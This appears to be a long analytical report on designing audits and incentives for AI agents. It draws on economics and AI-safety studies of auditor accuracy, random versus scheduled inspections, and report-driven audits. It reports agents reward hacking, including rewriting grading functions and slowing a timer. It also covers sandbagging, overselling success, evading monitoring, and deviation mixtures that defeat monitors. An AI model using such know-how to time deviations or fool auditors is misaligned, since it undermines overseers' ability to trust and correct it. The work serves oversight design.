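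The saving disappears if the company reports the first result early. A compliant agent has no flag after the first task 98% of the time, and if it learns this, it can skip the checks on the second task at no risk. The scheme also needs a penalty of 1,250, which at 4 per task is the income from more than 300 tasks, and each further task in the group multiplies the necessary penalty by 50. Only a very patient agent has that much to lose, which is why the result of Abreu and colleagues depends on a low interest rate.

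### More than one way to deviate

The company in the example worries about one kind of deviation, whereas *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) studies monitors that must tell honest work from two kinds at once, such as reward hacking and strategic concealment. The paper compares monitors by Blackwell dominance. One monitor dominates another if its signals can be scrambled to reproduce the other's, so anyone making a decision would do at least as well with the dominant monitor.

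Liu's two monitors each emit one of two signals, here called A and B.

| Chance of signal A | Honest work | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Monitor Q | 50% | 40% | 73% |

Monitor P separates each deviation from honest work more sharply than Q does, but Liu proves that P does not dominate Q for any number of observations. A decision problem from the paper shows why. Honest work and the two deviations are equally likely. The principal gets 2 for allowing an honest agent to continue, 1 for restricting a deviating one, and nothing for either mistake. Under P, the two deviations' signals have, on average, exactly the same distribution as those of honest work, so the monitor is useless for this decision and the principal's expected payoff is 0.67. Under Q, the expected payoff is 0.71.

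In an application to AI agents, Liu has the principal review blocks of n independent tasks and restrict the agent if a given signal appears at least once. The agent loses L when the principal restricts it. According to the paper, this rule deters deviations with a gain of up to

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L for deviation 1, and

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (4/15)ⁿ]L for deviation 2.

The factor δⁿ accounts for the delay until the end of the block, and the expression in brackets is meant to be the probability that a deviating agent triggers the rule under monitor Q. Liu describes restriction after signal B, but the expression matches restriction after signal A. More importantly, the formulas leave out false alarms. Honest work produces each signal half the time, so the rule restricts an honest agent with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

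| Chance of restriction | Honest work | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| n = 2 | 75% | 64% | 93% |
| n = 5 | 97% | 92% | 99.9% |

The rule restricts an honest agent more often than one that commits deviation 1, so it rewards that deviation, and a larger L increases the reward. A rule that used signal B would reward deviation 2 in the same way. Even for the deviation that the rule does catch, the net deterrent is δⁿ[(1/2)ⁿ − (4/15)ⁿ]L, which is largest when n = 1. Longer blocks mainly add false alarms, because a single signal is enough to trigger the rule. The formulas also compare the gain from one deviation with the signals that n deviations would produce.

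An agent that randomly chose deviation 1 on 70% of its tasks and deviation 2 on the other 30% would produce signal A half the time, exactly as honest work does. If both deviations benefit the agent, no rule based on this monitor's signals can deter that mixture, however many tasks the principal reviews. This is the case p = q again, and an example of Hermalin and Katz's result about mixtures that leave the evidence unchanged.

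Another monitor in Liu's paper avoids the problem by identifying the specific fault. It identifies each deviation with some probability and otherwise issues a report drawn from the same noise as its reports on honest work. Suppose it identifies every deviation half the time and the noise produces a "no fault" report 90% of the time. It then reports a fault on 10% of honest tasks and 55% of deviating ones, whichever deviation or mixture the agent chooses. A designer who faces several kinds of deviation should therefore calculate p − q for each separately and check that no mixture produces the same pattern of reports as honest work.

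### How accurate AI auditors are

The error rates so far are invented. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured real ones for language models that read other AI agents' logs. They started from *MALT* (2025), a labelled collection of 10,919 agent transcripts on software and research tasks, assembled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They reran METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt close to METR's to make the results comparable. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs.

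In METR's setup, the auditor reads a transcript in chunks and scores the suspected misconduct from 0 to 10. A transcript is flagged if its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more misconduct through, so a catch rate can be interpreted only alongside a false-alarm rate. These results use a threshold that flags 5% of benign runs.

| Misconduct | METR's best auditors, 2025 | Hall and Thompson's strongest auditors, 2026 | Where the cases came from |
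|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | nearly all | Agents did it unprompted |
| Sandbagging | 78% | around 80% | Mostly synthetic |

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or hiding an ability. METR found no natural examples of most types of sandbagging, including the most severe, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. METR warns that these instructed examples are often obvious. An agent that sandbagged without being told to could be much harder to catch, and some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

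The reward-hacking cases are natural, but MALT contains only 103 of them. METR found them through anomalous scores, suspicious keywords and automated classification, which all favour conspicuous hacks. In one case Hall and Thompson describe, OpenAI's o3 rewrote a grading function so that every submission would pass, and every auditor caught it. Auditors also miss blatant cases. In one run from METR's collection, an agent slowed the clock that timed its own program, but o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and praised the agent's legitimate optimizations.

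Suppose the software company's auditor catches 87% of skipped checks and flags 5% of compliant work. If the company audits 20% of tasks, p is 0.174 and q is 0.01, and the required δ falls from 0.83 to about 0.52. Even with no future work at stake, auditing 31% of tasks would secure compliance, compared with 63% for the example's weaker audits. Skipping a required check differs from both reward hacking on a benchmark and sandbagging, so the company would have to measure its own rates by planting known cases in the queue.

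Such an auditor can deter deviations even if most of its flags are false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Among 1,000 sessions with a 2% rate of misconduct, an auditor with the error rates above would catch 17 of the 20 bad sessions and flag 49 of the 980 good ones. Nearly three quarters of its flags would be false, and catching all 20 bad sessions would barely change that share. If the penalties made misconduct rarer, the share of false flags would rise further, as in Green and Porter's cartel.

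Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is but not feasible where a principal must catch nearly every instance. Deterrence requires only a large enough gap between p and q, whatever share of the flags is correct. But a high share of false flags is a reason to keep automatic penalties small and reversible and, as far as reviewing time allows, to have a person confirm a flag before a heavy penalty is imposed.

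Repeated errors do more damage than independent errors at the same average rate. The calculation for the 100-task review assumed independent flags. An auditor that misreads one project's unusual test command will flag every compliant task on that project, and an agent assigned there will fail the review however careful it is. Auditors can also err repeatedly in the agent's favour. Hall and Thompson quote METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the ..." it was reviewing. Reviewing more tasks doesn't average out either kind of error. A designer can look for these errors by comparing error rates across projects and agents, or by giving a sample of tasks to a different auditor.

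The auditor's training also affects q. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and made half of the training cases benign. The auditor improved, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. They could not keep false positives low without the benign cases.

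Measured catch rates can also go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. METR's results suggest that accuracy might fall first for sandbagging. Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the auditor clearly reduced the detection of sandbagging, but made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, which shows up in the code. A company whose auditor relies on such reasoning should measure p and q again whenever it changes the agent's model.

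## Deciding when and how often to inspect over time

At δ = 0.9, the company can keep its agent running the checks by auditing 9.1% of tasks at random. It could also set audit dates in advance, audit less as the agent builds up a record, or concentrate audits on certain tasks. The calculations below again assume no false alarms, and that the company carries out the audits it announces, although an inspector may be tempted to skip them.

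### Random or predictable dates

Suppose the company audits every eleventh task and the agent knows this. If each audit covers only the audited task, the agent runs the checks on that task and skips them on the other ten. US nursing homes show a similar pattern. Their inspections are typically unannounced but often follow a predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same cycle.

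Audits on fixed dates can still deter violations if they also cover earlier work. Suppose the company keeps complete session logs, and on every eleventh task an auditor reads all the logs since the last review, catching each skipped check half the time. An agent that skips the checks throughout gains 13.7 in present value, but the auditor is almost certain to catch it. The agent then loses the fee of 8 and future work worth 36, a total of 44. Discounted to the first task, that loss is 15.3, which exceeds the gain, so the agent complies. With a review every twelve tasks, the gain would be 14.4 and the discounted loss 13.8, so the agent would skip the checks.

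*Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) cites a 2023 model by Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle in which inspections reveal past shirking. An agent works on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the principal terminates the project if the agent fails an inspection. Predictable inspections are best for innovation, where work mainly brings the breakthrough closer, while random ones are typically best for maintenance, where work mainly prevents breakdowns.

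The difference arises because shirking changes how long the project lasts. A researcher who shirks delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so the project will probably still be running when a scheduled inspection arrives. A guard who shirks may cause a breakdown before the inspection, so a distant inspection date has little effect. Random dates help with the guard because some inspections come soon. Suppose the agent values permanent shirking at 2 and permanent work at 1. The cheapest random schedule then costs 50% more than the cheapest fixed one if shirking halves the rate at which the agent discounts the project's future, and 17% less if shirking doubles that rate.

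The choice also depends on how often shirking leaves traces and how long they last. If shirking only sometimes leaves a trace, a second inspection soon after the first reveals little, which is a reason to space inspections out. If traces disappear, an agent can pass by behaving well just before a known inspection date, which is a reason to randomise. A company that deletes its logs after a week therefore needs random audits more than one that keeps them for a year.

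Fixed dates also suit a principal that inspects to learn something. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality depends on its past effort and whose profits depend on its reputation. The firm's incentive at any moment depends on how soon it expects the next inspection. A fixed schedule that gives just enough incentive right after an inspection gives more than necessary later on, whereas a constant random chance of inspection gives just enough at all times. For example, if the expected discount factor on the next inspection must always be at least one half, random inspections can be 44% further apart on average than fixed ones.

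But a random inspection may come when the principal has little left to learn. When inspections serve both to inform the principal and to motivate firms, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After an inspection, each firm has a fixed "holiday" during which it isn't inspected. When the holiday ends, the principal inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to a pool from which it draws at random. A principal that monitors many firms can also make random inspection credible by committing to inspect a certain fraction of them every period. A company with many agents could do the same, since a provider can count audits more easily than it can check whether a draw was random.

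Outside reviews of AI developers involve the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers reviews at the developer's discretion, periodic reviews, reviews triggered by events and unannounced spot checks, and notes that evaluators can combine them. A predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave.

### Lowering or raising the rate

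To deter a deviation, the company must detect it with a probability of at least the agent's gain from deviating divided by everything the agent would lose if caught. The company can therefore audit less when the agent has more to lose. It can increase that potential loss with a deferred stake, a payment that the agent has earned but receives later and forfeits if the company flags a deviation.

| Deferred stake | Total loss after a flag | Required detection probability (p) | Audit rate |
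|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 64 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 84 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The company could build up the stake by holding back 2 from each fee of 8 and returning the total when the work ends. If δ reflects only the chance that the work ends, the delay costs the agent nothing. The stake reaches 20 after ten tasks and 40 after twenty, and the company can audit less as it grows, but at δ = 0.9 only about one relationship in eight lasts for twenty more tasks. A third party should hold the money, because once the work ends the company has no future business with the agent to lose by keeping it.

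Monitoring also becomes less frequent in *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2023), where the wage is fixed and the principal commits to a monitoring plan. The principal chooses how precise each signal about the agent's effort is, and pays more for precision. Under the best plan, bad news is rare and leads to immediate dismissal. Over time the bad news becomes more precise and the job becomes more valuable to the agent. The bad news also becomes rarer, fast enough that the relationship has a positive chance of lasting forever.

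Wong attributes the rising precision to what the agent learns from the signals. When a signal changes the agent's prospects, the agent also learns its current standing, which gives it more ways to time a deviation. As more comes to depend on each signal, the principal does better with fewer, more reliable ones. For the software company, this suggests frequent quick scans of a new agent's logs, followed by rarer and more thorough audits. The signals are never conclusive, though, so the principal may dismiss an agent that worked hard throughout.

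Economists disagree about what to look for when the agent has little to lose. Dai, Wang and Yang (2023) find in *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* that the principal should then look only for evidence that the agent worked, and reward the agent when it appears. Once the agent's continuation value (its expected payoff from the rest of the contract) passes a threshold, the principal should look mainly for evidence that the agent didn't work. Wong attributes the first result to their assumption that conclusive news arrives at a fixed rate. According to Wong, frequent but inconclusive bad news works better if the principal can choose both how often news arrives and how precise it is.

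The audit rate should rise when the agent knows that the work is about to end. If the company has committed to a series of twenty tasks and wants the checks run on all of them, it must audit the last four with probabilities of about 23%, 27%, 34% and 50%. Ahmadzadeh cites a model by Zihao Li and Jonathan Libgober (2026) in which a principal searches for one good project with the help of a biased agent. In that model, verification declines as a deadline approaches, but if it is expensive enough, the principal delays it until later in the search.

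### Ahmadzadeh's model of verification and trust

Ahmadzadeh's own model explains how verified good conduct can reduce later verification. A principal pays an agent a fixed wage to investigate cases and decide them. Ahmadzadeh's example is a visa officer, who must study each application to learn whether the applicant qualifies and who may lean towards one answer whatever the evidence. Each period has four steps:

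1. The principal keeps the agent or dismisses it permanently.
2. The agent privately decides whether to work. Work is costly, reveals the right answer and produces evidence of it.
3. The agent announces one of two answers. It gets an extra benefit from its favoured answer, whether or not that answer is right.
4. The principal decides whether to pay for verification, which asks the agent for its evidence.

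The principal gains from right answers but doesn't observe its own payoff, so it can't judge the agent by results. It also can't pay bonuses, and has to rely on verification, workload and dismissal. Ahmadzadeh solves for the principal's best equilibrium, in which the agent complies whenever the principal expects it to work, so verification never uncovers a violation.

The agent's continuation value summarises the whole history. Each verification that confirms compliance raises this value, and the principal then verifies less often. While the value is low, the principal verifies both answers, because the agent might otherwise skip the investigation and give the answer it likes less. At higher values, the agent is no longer tempted to do this, and the principal verifies only the answer the agent prefers.

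After enough confirmed compliance, the principal rewards the agent by no longer expecting it to work in every period. A version of the running example shows why this reduces the need for verification. Suppose an audit always reveals whether the agent ran the checks, dismissal is the only penalty, and the agent has no bias. If the agent must always run the checks, its job is worth 40 to it, and the company has to audit 5.6% of tasks. If the company instead promises that, after passing a certain number of audits, the agent may skip the checks forever and keep its job, the job is worth 60 to the agent once it reaches that point.

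| Passed audits still needed | Audit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| No lighter work promised | 5.6% |

The promise of lighter work reduces auditing at every stage before the agent receives it, while the principal bears the cost of this reward only once. Ahmadzadeh calls this accumulation "snowballing" and proves that the principal always uses lighter work as a reward, however cheap verification is and however much harm shirking does. If verification is cheaper, the agent still gets lighter work but has to pass more audits first.

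But the gain can be tiny. In an example where checked work is worth 12 to the company, unchecked work is worth 5, and each task costs 8, the gain depends on the cost of an audit. If an audit costs 50, promising lighter work after two passed audits raises the relationship's value to the company from 12.2 to 13.2. If an audit costs 10, the promise raises the value only if the agent must first pass at least twelve audits, and even then it adds only a few millionths to a value of 34.4. Ahmadzadeh notes that the net gain approaches zero as the number of audits grows. A company with cheap audits therefore loses almost nothing by never relaxing its rules.

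A strongly biased agent eventually loses its job even if it always complies. To deter the agent from giving its favoured answer when that answer is wrong, the principal first verifies it more often than the other answer. Once the principal has stopped verifying the other answer altogether, it can't widen the gap by verifying that answer less, so it also ties the agent's continuation value (what the agent expects to gain from the rest of the relationship) to its answers. An unverified favoured answer lowers that value, and the other answer raises it. A long run of unverified favoured answers therefore leads to dismissal, even if every answer was right.

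The principal is certain to dismiss the agent eventually if the agent's expected benefit from the bias exceeds its cost of work. Suppose the favoured answer is right in 40% of cases and work costs 2. If the agent gains 10 from giving the favoured answer, its expected benefit is 4, so the principal eventually dismisses it. If the agent gains only 4, its expected benefit is 1.6, so the principal keeps verifying both answers while trust is low and never dismisses a compliant agent. The principal may still prefer a more biased agent, because that agent is keener to investigate and prove that its favoured answer is right.

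If the principal can commit to its future actions, it lets the agent permanently stop working with positive probability. Without commitment, the principal would rather dismiss an agent that no longer works, and the agent knows this. The principal can therefore offer only a reduced workload, in which the agent still works some of the time. Dismissal doesn't require commitment, because each side's best response is to give up on the relationship if it expects the other to do so.

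The principal must also have a reason to verify when the time comes. The relationship after a passed audit must be worth at least the cost of the audit to the principal, and the agent must be able to see whether the principal verified. If the principal skips an audit required in equilibrium, the relationship collapses. A provider that can't see the company's audits couldn't respond this way.

### Which rewards an AI agent can receive

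A visa officer who is allowed to skip checks presumably enjoys the lighter work. For an AI provider on a flat fee, the same permission is valuable because it saves 2 in computing costs per task. It has no evident value to the model itself unless training rewards it, because a model doesn't get rest from being idle. The benefits of continued work and deferred pay also go to the provider first.

Tian treats future authorization as a reward or penalty for current behaviour, and lists access to tools and computing power among the things a designer can control. More authority makes the agent's position more valuable but, unlike lighter work, may also increase what the agent can gain by misusing that position. A company that gives a reliable agent access to its production servers may therefore have to audit that agent more.

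Ahmadzadeh also shows that a principal who can pay flexible bonuses doesn't need to use lighter work or dismissal. The principal can instead pay for each verified success and keep the probability of verification constant. A company that can pay its provider this way has little reason to reward an agent by letting it work carelessly.

### Inspecting by what the agent could gain

Most tasks in the running example have a deviation gain of 2. Suppose one task requires a long security review, and the agent would gain 11 by skipping it. At δ = 0.9, the agent has 44 to lose, so the company needs a detection probability of 11/44 = 25%, which means auditing half the time. At the ordinary audit rate of 9.1%, the agent's expected loss from skipping the review is only 2. Adding a deferred stake of 40 lowers the required audit rate only to 26%.

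A good record on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't justify light checks on high-stakes work. It shows that the agent complied when it could gain 2 by violating, and an agent waiting for a better opportunity would have the same record.

Setting the audit rate according to each task's stakes requires far fewer audits than raising the rate for every task. If one task in twenty has a gain of 11, the company needs about 11 audits per 100 tasks, compared with 50 under a uniform rate. But the company has to recognise the tempting tasks in advance. If only the agent can tell them apart, the company must audit every task at the higher rate.

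The calculation is based on the agent's gain from deviating, which may be small even on a task where a mistake would be very harmful. Potential harm is a reason to allow a wider margin of error when estimating that gain, or to block the deviation.

### Inspecting where past data point

Data about past violations can make inspections far more productive. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) describes how New York City combined municipal records to find illegally divided homes. The share of cases in which inspectors found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. This share measures how well inspectors found violations, but it doesn't show whether owners committed fewer of them.

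In the model of Che and colleagues, opportunities for violations come and go without the principal seeing them. For the software company, one such opportunity could be a flaw in the test server that lets agents fake a passing result until someone fixes it. Catching a violation proves that the opportunity is present. If audits find nothing, the company becomes more confident that the opportunity has passed, but only while it keeps auditing.

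A short-sighted company audits only when the current danger seems to justify the cost. It stops when things look safe, and then it can't tell when the danger returns. Che and colleagues prove that using data this way is no better in the long run than ignoring it. Under the best policy, the company never stops auditing completely. When the estimated risk falls to a certain level, the company audits just enough to hold the estimate there.

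This policy also helps the company commit to auditing. Agents can expect the audits to continue because the company wants the information for its own sake, so they commit fewer violations. The benefit disappears if the agents see the same detection data, since they can then continually adjust to the company's estimate. The result applies to a large population of agents, each of which rarely gets an opportunity to commit a violation and ignores its own effect on later audits. It doesn't cover a single agent that builds up a clean record on purpose.

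### Sharing a scarce inspector

If each agent does one task per period and needs a 9.1% audit rate to stay compliant, an inspector who can do one audit per period can keep eleven agents compliant. If the company spreads its audits evenly over twenty agents, each faces a 5% audit rate, and all twenty skip the checks. The company would do better to audit eleven of them at 9.1% and tell them so. Varas and colleagues cite a related conclusion by Edward Lazear (2006) that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

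With deferred stakes, the same inspection capacity can cover more agents. One inspector can cover sixteen agents when each has a stake of 20, and twenty-one when each has a stake of 40. Eilon Solan and Chang Zhao (2021) study a repeated game in which a principal with commitment power can inspect at most one of two agents in each period. According to Ahmadzadeh, they show that postponing rewards frees resources for verification. Varas and colleagues add that full compliance is impossible in this setting, so the inspector tries to maximize compliance over time.

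### Letting the agent's report decide what to audit

A company that can do only a few audits might use them where the agent reports a problem, but this gives the agent a reason not to report problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this effect in language models' explanations of their own answers. A model answers a question and rates the importance of each part of the input, such as a number in a maths problem, from 0 to 1. The verifier changes each part three times, one part at a time, and records how often the answer changes. The model loses points based on the squared difference between its rating and that frequency.

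Honest ratings are best if the verifier chooses audits independently of the report, but they may not be if it audits each part in proportion to its reported importance. Suppose two parts each change the answer half the time, and the verifier can audit one of them. Honest ratings of 0.5 lose 0.083 points on average, because an audit of three trials can't measure a rate of exactly one half. Ratings of zero avoid this loss because the verifier then audits neither part.

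A bonus for every audited part that the model had reported as important doesn't solve the problem, because the model can then gain by exaggerating the importance of parts that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues propose a floor, which reserves some of the audit budget for parts chosen regardless of the report. In the two-part example, the model does better by reporting honestly than by reporting zeros if the floor takes up more than a quarter of the budget. Their theorem compares honest reporting only with complete suppression, so it doesn't rule out gains from partial distortion.

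The researchers first tested the theory on 4,000 cases from five models and four sets of questions, with a simulated agent that computed its best report.

| Audit rule | Parts that the simulated agent rated truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63% |
| The same, with a bonus for reporting | 37% |
| Independent of the report | 100% |
| 10% floor, the rest by report | About 98% |

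The 63% in the first row makes proportional auditing look more effective than it was. The agent apparently suppressed every part that mattered and was truthful only about parts with no influence, whose correct rating is zero. When the bonus made exaggeration profitable, the agent exaggerated the same 63%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each model chose from a menu of reports that included an honest one and one that rated everything zero. When the expected reward was printed next to each option, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and honesty under independent auditing. This shows that they can pick the option with the highest stated reward when told to. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule.

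In another test, the models played several rounds and saw their scores. Proportional auditing led to more suppression than fully independent auditing, and the difference was clearer for Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a longer, twenty-round game. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as directional, because the models didn't consistently find the best strategy without explicit guidance. The test compared only these two methods, so the evidence for a 10% floor comes from the theory and the simulated agent.

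Reserving 10% of audits for a random draw wouldn't be enough for the software company. Suppose it audits 20% of tasks, mostly those on which the agent reports a problem. An agent that skips the checks and reports success then has a 2% chance of being audited, so its expected loss is 0.44, while it gains 2 by skipping them. To meet the compliance condition, random audits alone must cover 9.1% of tasks. Only audits beyond that can safely depend on the agent's report.

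Reviews triggered by events have a similar weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a developer would have to tell the evaluators when a trigger occurs, and the two sides may disagree about whether it warrants a new review. Periodic or random reviews would limit what a developer could gain by staying silent.

The company can also treat a violation more leniently if the agent reports it than if an inspection finds it. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a principal that uses costly inspections to motivate an agent to comply and to report lapses voluntarily. In the running example with random audits of 20% of tasks, an agent that hides a skipped check loses 4.4 on average. A penalty of 3 for admitting it would still exceed the gain of 2 from skipping it, so the agent would have no reason to skip the checks deliberately. If a missing tool kept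 it from running them, it would do better to admit this than to hide it.

### Collecting evidence and using it

Tian separates the ability to collect monitoring evidence from the policy for using it. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything may not be best, and how the designer uses the evidence can change the agent's hidden actions. A company that logs every session still has to decide which logs to audit, what to tell the agent and which results should affect the agent's future work.

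Announcing audits in advance can help or hurt, even when the amount of auditing stays the same. If the company audits 20% of tasks at random and tells the agent beforehand which ones, the agent skips the checks on the other 80%. Without the announcement, it would run the checks on every task.

But suppose the company can audit only 5% of tasks. If the agent knows only that rate, it skips the checks every time. The company could instead mark a random 63% of tasks as open to audit before the agent starts, then audit about 8% of those and none of the others. The agent would then run the checks on every marked task, because its expected loss from skipping them would just equal its gain. If the company can also tell which tasks matter most, it should mark those first, provided the agent's gain from skipping the checks is no larger on them.

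## Checking that future consequences affect the AI agent

At δ = 0.9, the prospect of losing future work lets the company audit 9.1% of tasks instead of half. This δ describes the customer relationship, in which there is a 90% chance after each task that the company has another to give. But those later tasks may not affect how the agent does the present one.

### Whose future is at stake

A flag can affect the future of an instance, a model or a provider. An instance is one copy of a model running in one session. The model is the set of weights its instances share, and the provider is the firm that runs the model and collects the fees.

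These futures differ in length. An instance that handles one task and then closes has no later tasks to lose. Under the earlier calculation for a known last task, an agent complies only if at least four more tasks follow the current one. In a session of five tasks, an instance whose conduct depended only on that session would run the checks on the first task and skip them on the other four. The model's future lasts until a new version replaces it, while the provider's can last for years.

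Let L be the future loss from a flag, meaning what the agent can expect after a clean task minus what it can expect after a flagged one. The compliance condition is then

g ≤ p(S + L)

Under permanent dismissal, the agent loses L = δV, which is 36 in the running example. If it loses less, its effective discount factor is the δ that would produce the same L under permanent dismissal. Since V = 4/(1 − δ), this effective δ is L/(L + 4). The chance of further work is 90% throughout the table.

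| What happens after a flag | L | Effective δ | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company dismisses the agent for good | 36 | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| The same, but before each task there is a 20% chance that a new version would have replaced the agent anyway | 10.3 | 0.72 | 22% |
| The agent returns under a new name at a cost of 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 33% |
| An identical copy takes over, or the session was about to end | 0 | 0 | 50% |

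The second row describes the model's future. If the provider also supplies the new version, its own loss from dismissal is still 36.

If the provider replaces an excluded instance with a copy, the exclusion causes no loss. Copying can also increase the loss. If the provider runs ten copies for the company and loses the whole contract when the company flags any of them, L is 360. Identical copies may well all skip the checks at once, but auditing about 1.1% of tasks would deter even that. However, a single false alarm would end the contract for all ten copies.

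Memory loss has a less direct effect. The company keeps the record of flags, so it can dismiss an agent that remembers nothing. But an agent without memory can take earlier penalties into account only if its training reflected them or its instructions mention them. Su counts memory among the things that raise δ, together with a stable account, a record of tenure and credible promises of future resources. Su proposes measuring δ as the share of the agent's future payoff that depends on its current identity surviving. That share describes how the company's rules treat the agent, but the agent's conduct may not reflect it.

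### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional incentives can govern AI agents. Profit shares, bonuses and penalties appeal to an agent's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. This also makes enforcement difficult, because an agent that does not value money, freedom or its reputation loses nothing it cares about when a principal fines it, dismisses it or criticises it in public. Dismissal may also harm the principal if the agent does important work, and a capable agent might resist it.

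Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a motive to do so, but a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to do better. A larger penalty doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what it did wrong. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues studied partly fit this description, since in nearly all violations they had never opened the file containing the rule.

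A developer could try to give an agent the self-interest it lacks, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. One that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

The objection defeats a simple analogy with employees, but consequences could still change an AI agent's conduct, because the compliance condition requires only that the conduct respond to payoffs. Kolt notes Lemley and Casey's view that a penalty can deter a robot if its algorithm takes the cost into account. Kolt also notes an argument that AI producers may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly.

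Training is the most direct way to make an algorithm take a consequence into account. In the solver–auditor experiment, wrong answers became much rarer when the researchers varied the rewards. But training usually adds up rewards within an episode. If each episode is a single task, training does not connect skipping a check today with losing a contract next week, and the effective δ is zero. To change this, the developer would have to train on long series of tasks or subtract the later loss from the reward for the task that caused it, and a company that rents the model can do neither.

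Run-time allocations work even on an agent with no motives, because an agent without permission to submit code can't submit any. But threatening to restrict an agent later deters violations only if the threat affects what the agent does now.

Provider liability falls on a party that does care about money. It also covers failures of competence, because the provider loses the customer whether its agent won't run the checks or can't. By the earlier figures for δ = 0.9 and a 20% audit rate, the provider gains up to 12.6 per customer (40 − 27.4) by fixing an agent that always skips the checks. If retraining costs 1,000, the provider needs about 80 such customers to recover the cost. With fewer, it may prefer to let them leave, and the threat of dismissal then doesn't change the agent's behavior. The provider also has to find out why the agent skips the checks, and it can't learn this from the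 penalty.

### Su's persistence theorem

Su states the case for lasting identities as a theorem. The agent chooses high or low effort, which the principal can't see. The principal pays a bonus for each success it verifies. After a verified failure, it stops paying bonuses forever and the agent earns nothing more. With u_H and u_L for the agent's average payoffs per period from high and low effort, high effort is worthwhile if

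δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L

or at any δ if u_H is at least u_L. Su treats replacing the agent or wiping its memory and record as δ = 0.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the principal verifies outcomes half the time. High effort costs 3 and succeeds 90% of the time, while low effort costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. Then u_H = 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5 and u_L = 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2, so the threshold is 0.25.

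This is the earlier threshold for breaches that everyone sees, with a payoff of zero after the breach. It's correct only if low effort always ends the relationship and high effort never does. In Su's setting, the principal sees outcomes but not effort. Low effort leads to a verified failure in 20% of periods (0.5 × 0.4) and high effort in 5% (0.5 × 0.1). Accounting for both rates raises the threshold in the example from 0.25 to 0.71.

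Su's conclusion that a long relationship can make up for weak monitoring, and vice versa, still holds after this correction. In the example, verifying 60% of outcomes instead of 50% lowers the corrected threshold from 0.71 to 0.32. By Su's formula, a bonus of 13.40 would be enough to sustain high effort in the example even if the agent had no future (δ = 0). This contradicts Su's claim that no bonus, however large, can do so under imperfect verification.

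Su also accepts part of Kolt's warning. If continued operation is valuable to an agent, it has something to lose from termination, and a capable agent might learn to protect its position. Su's safeguards include giving new agents little authority and making resets easy for the principal. But if the principal may reset the agent's record at any time for unrelated reasons, the agent has less to lose from a flag.

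### What Su's experiments tested

The 240 runs mentioned earlier came from a two-by-two design, with the same 60 tasks in each of the four conditions. The tasks included finding a shared meeting time and answering questions from several documents. Su used a neutral prompt in half of the runs and, in the other half, told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Su also varied how the tasks were allocated. In the simpler allocation, a small model had one attempt at every task. In the richer one, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, every answer was checked, and one retry with feedback was allowed.

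| Prompt and allocation | Verified success | Success on scheduling, the hardest family |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, small model | 90% | 60% |
| Persuasive, small model | 87% | 53% |
| Neutral, richer allocation | 100% | 100% |
| Persuasive, richer allocation | 100% | 100% |

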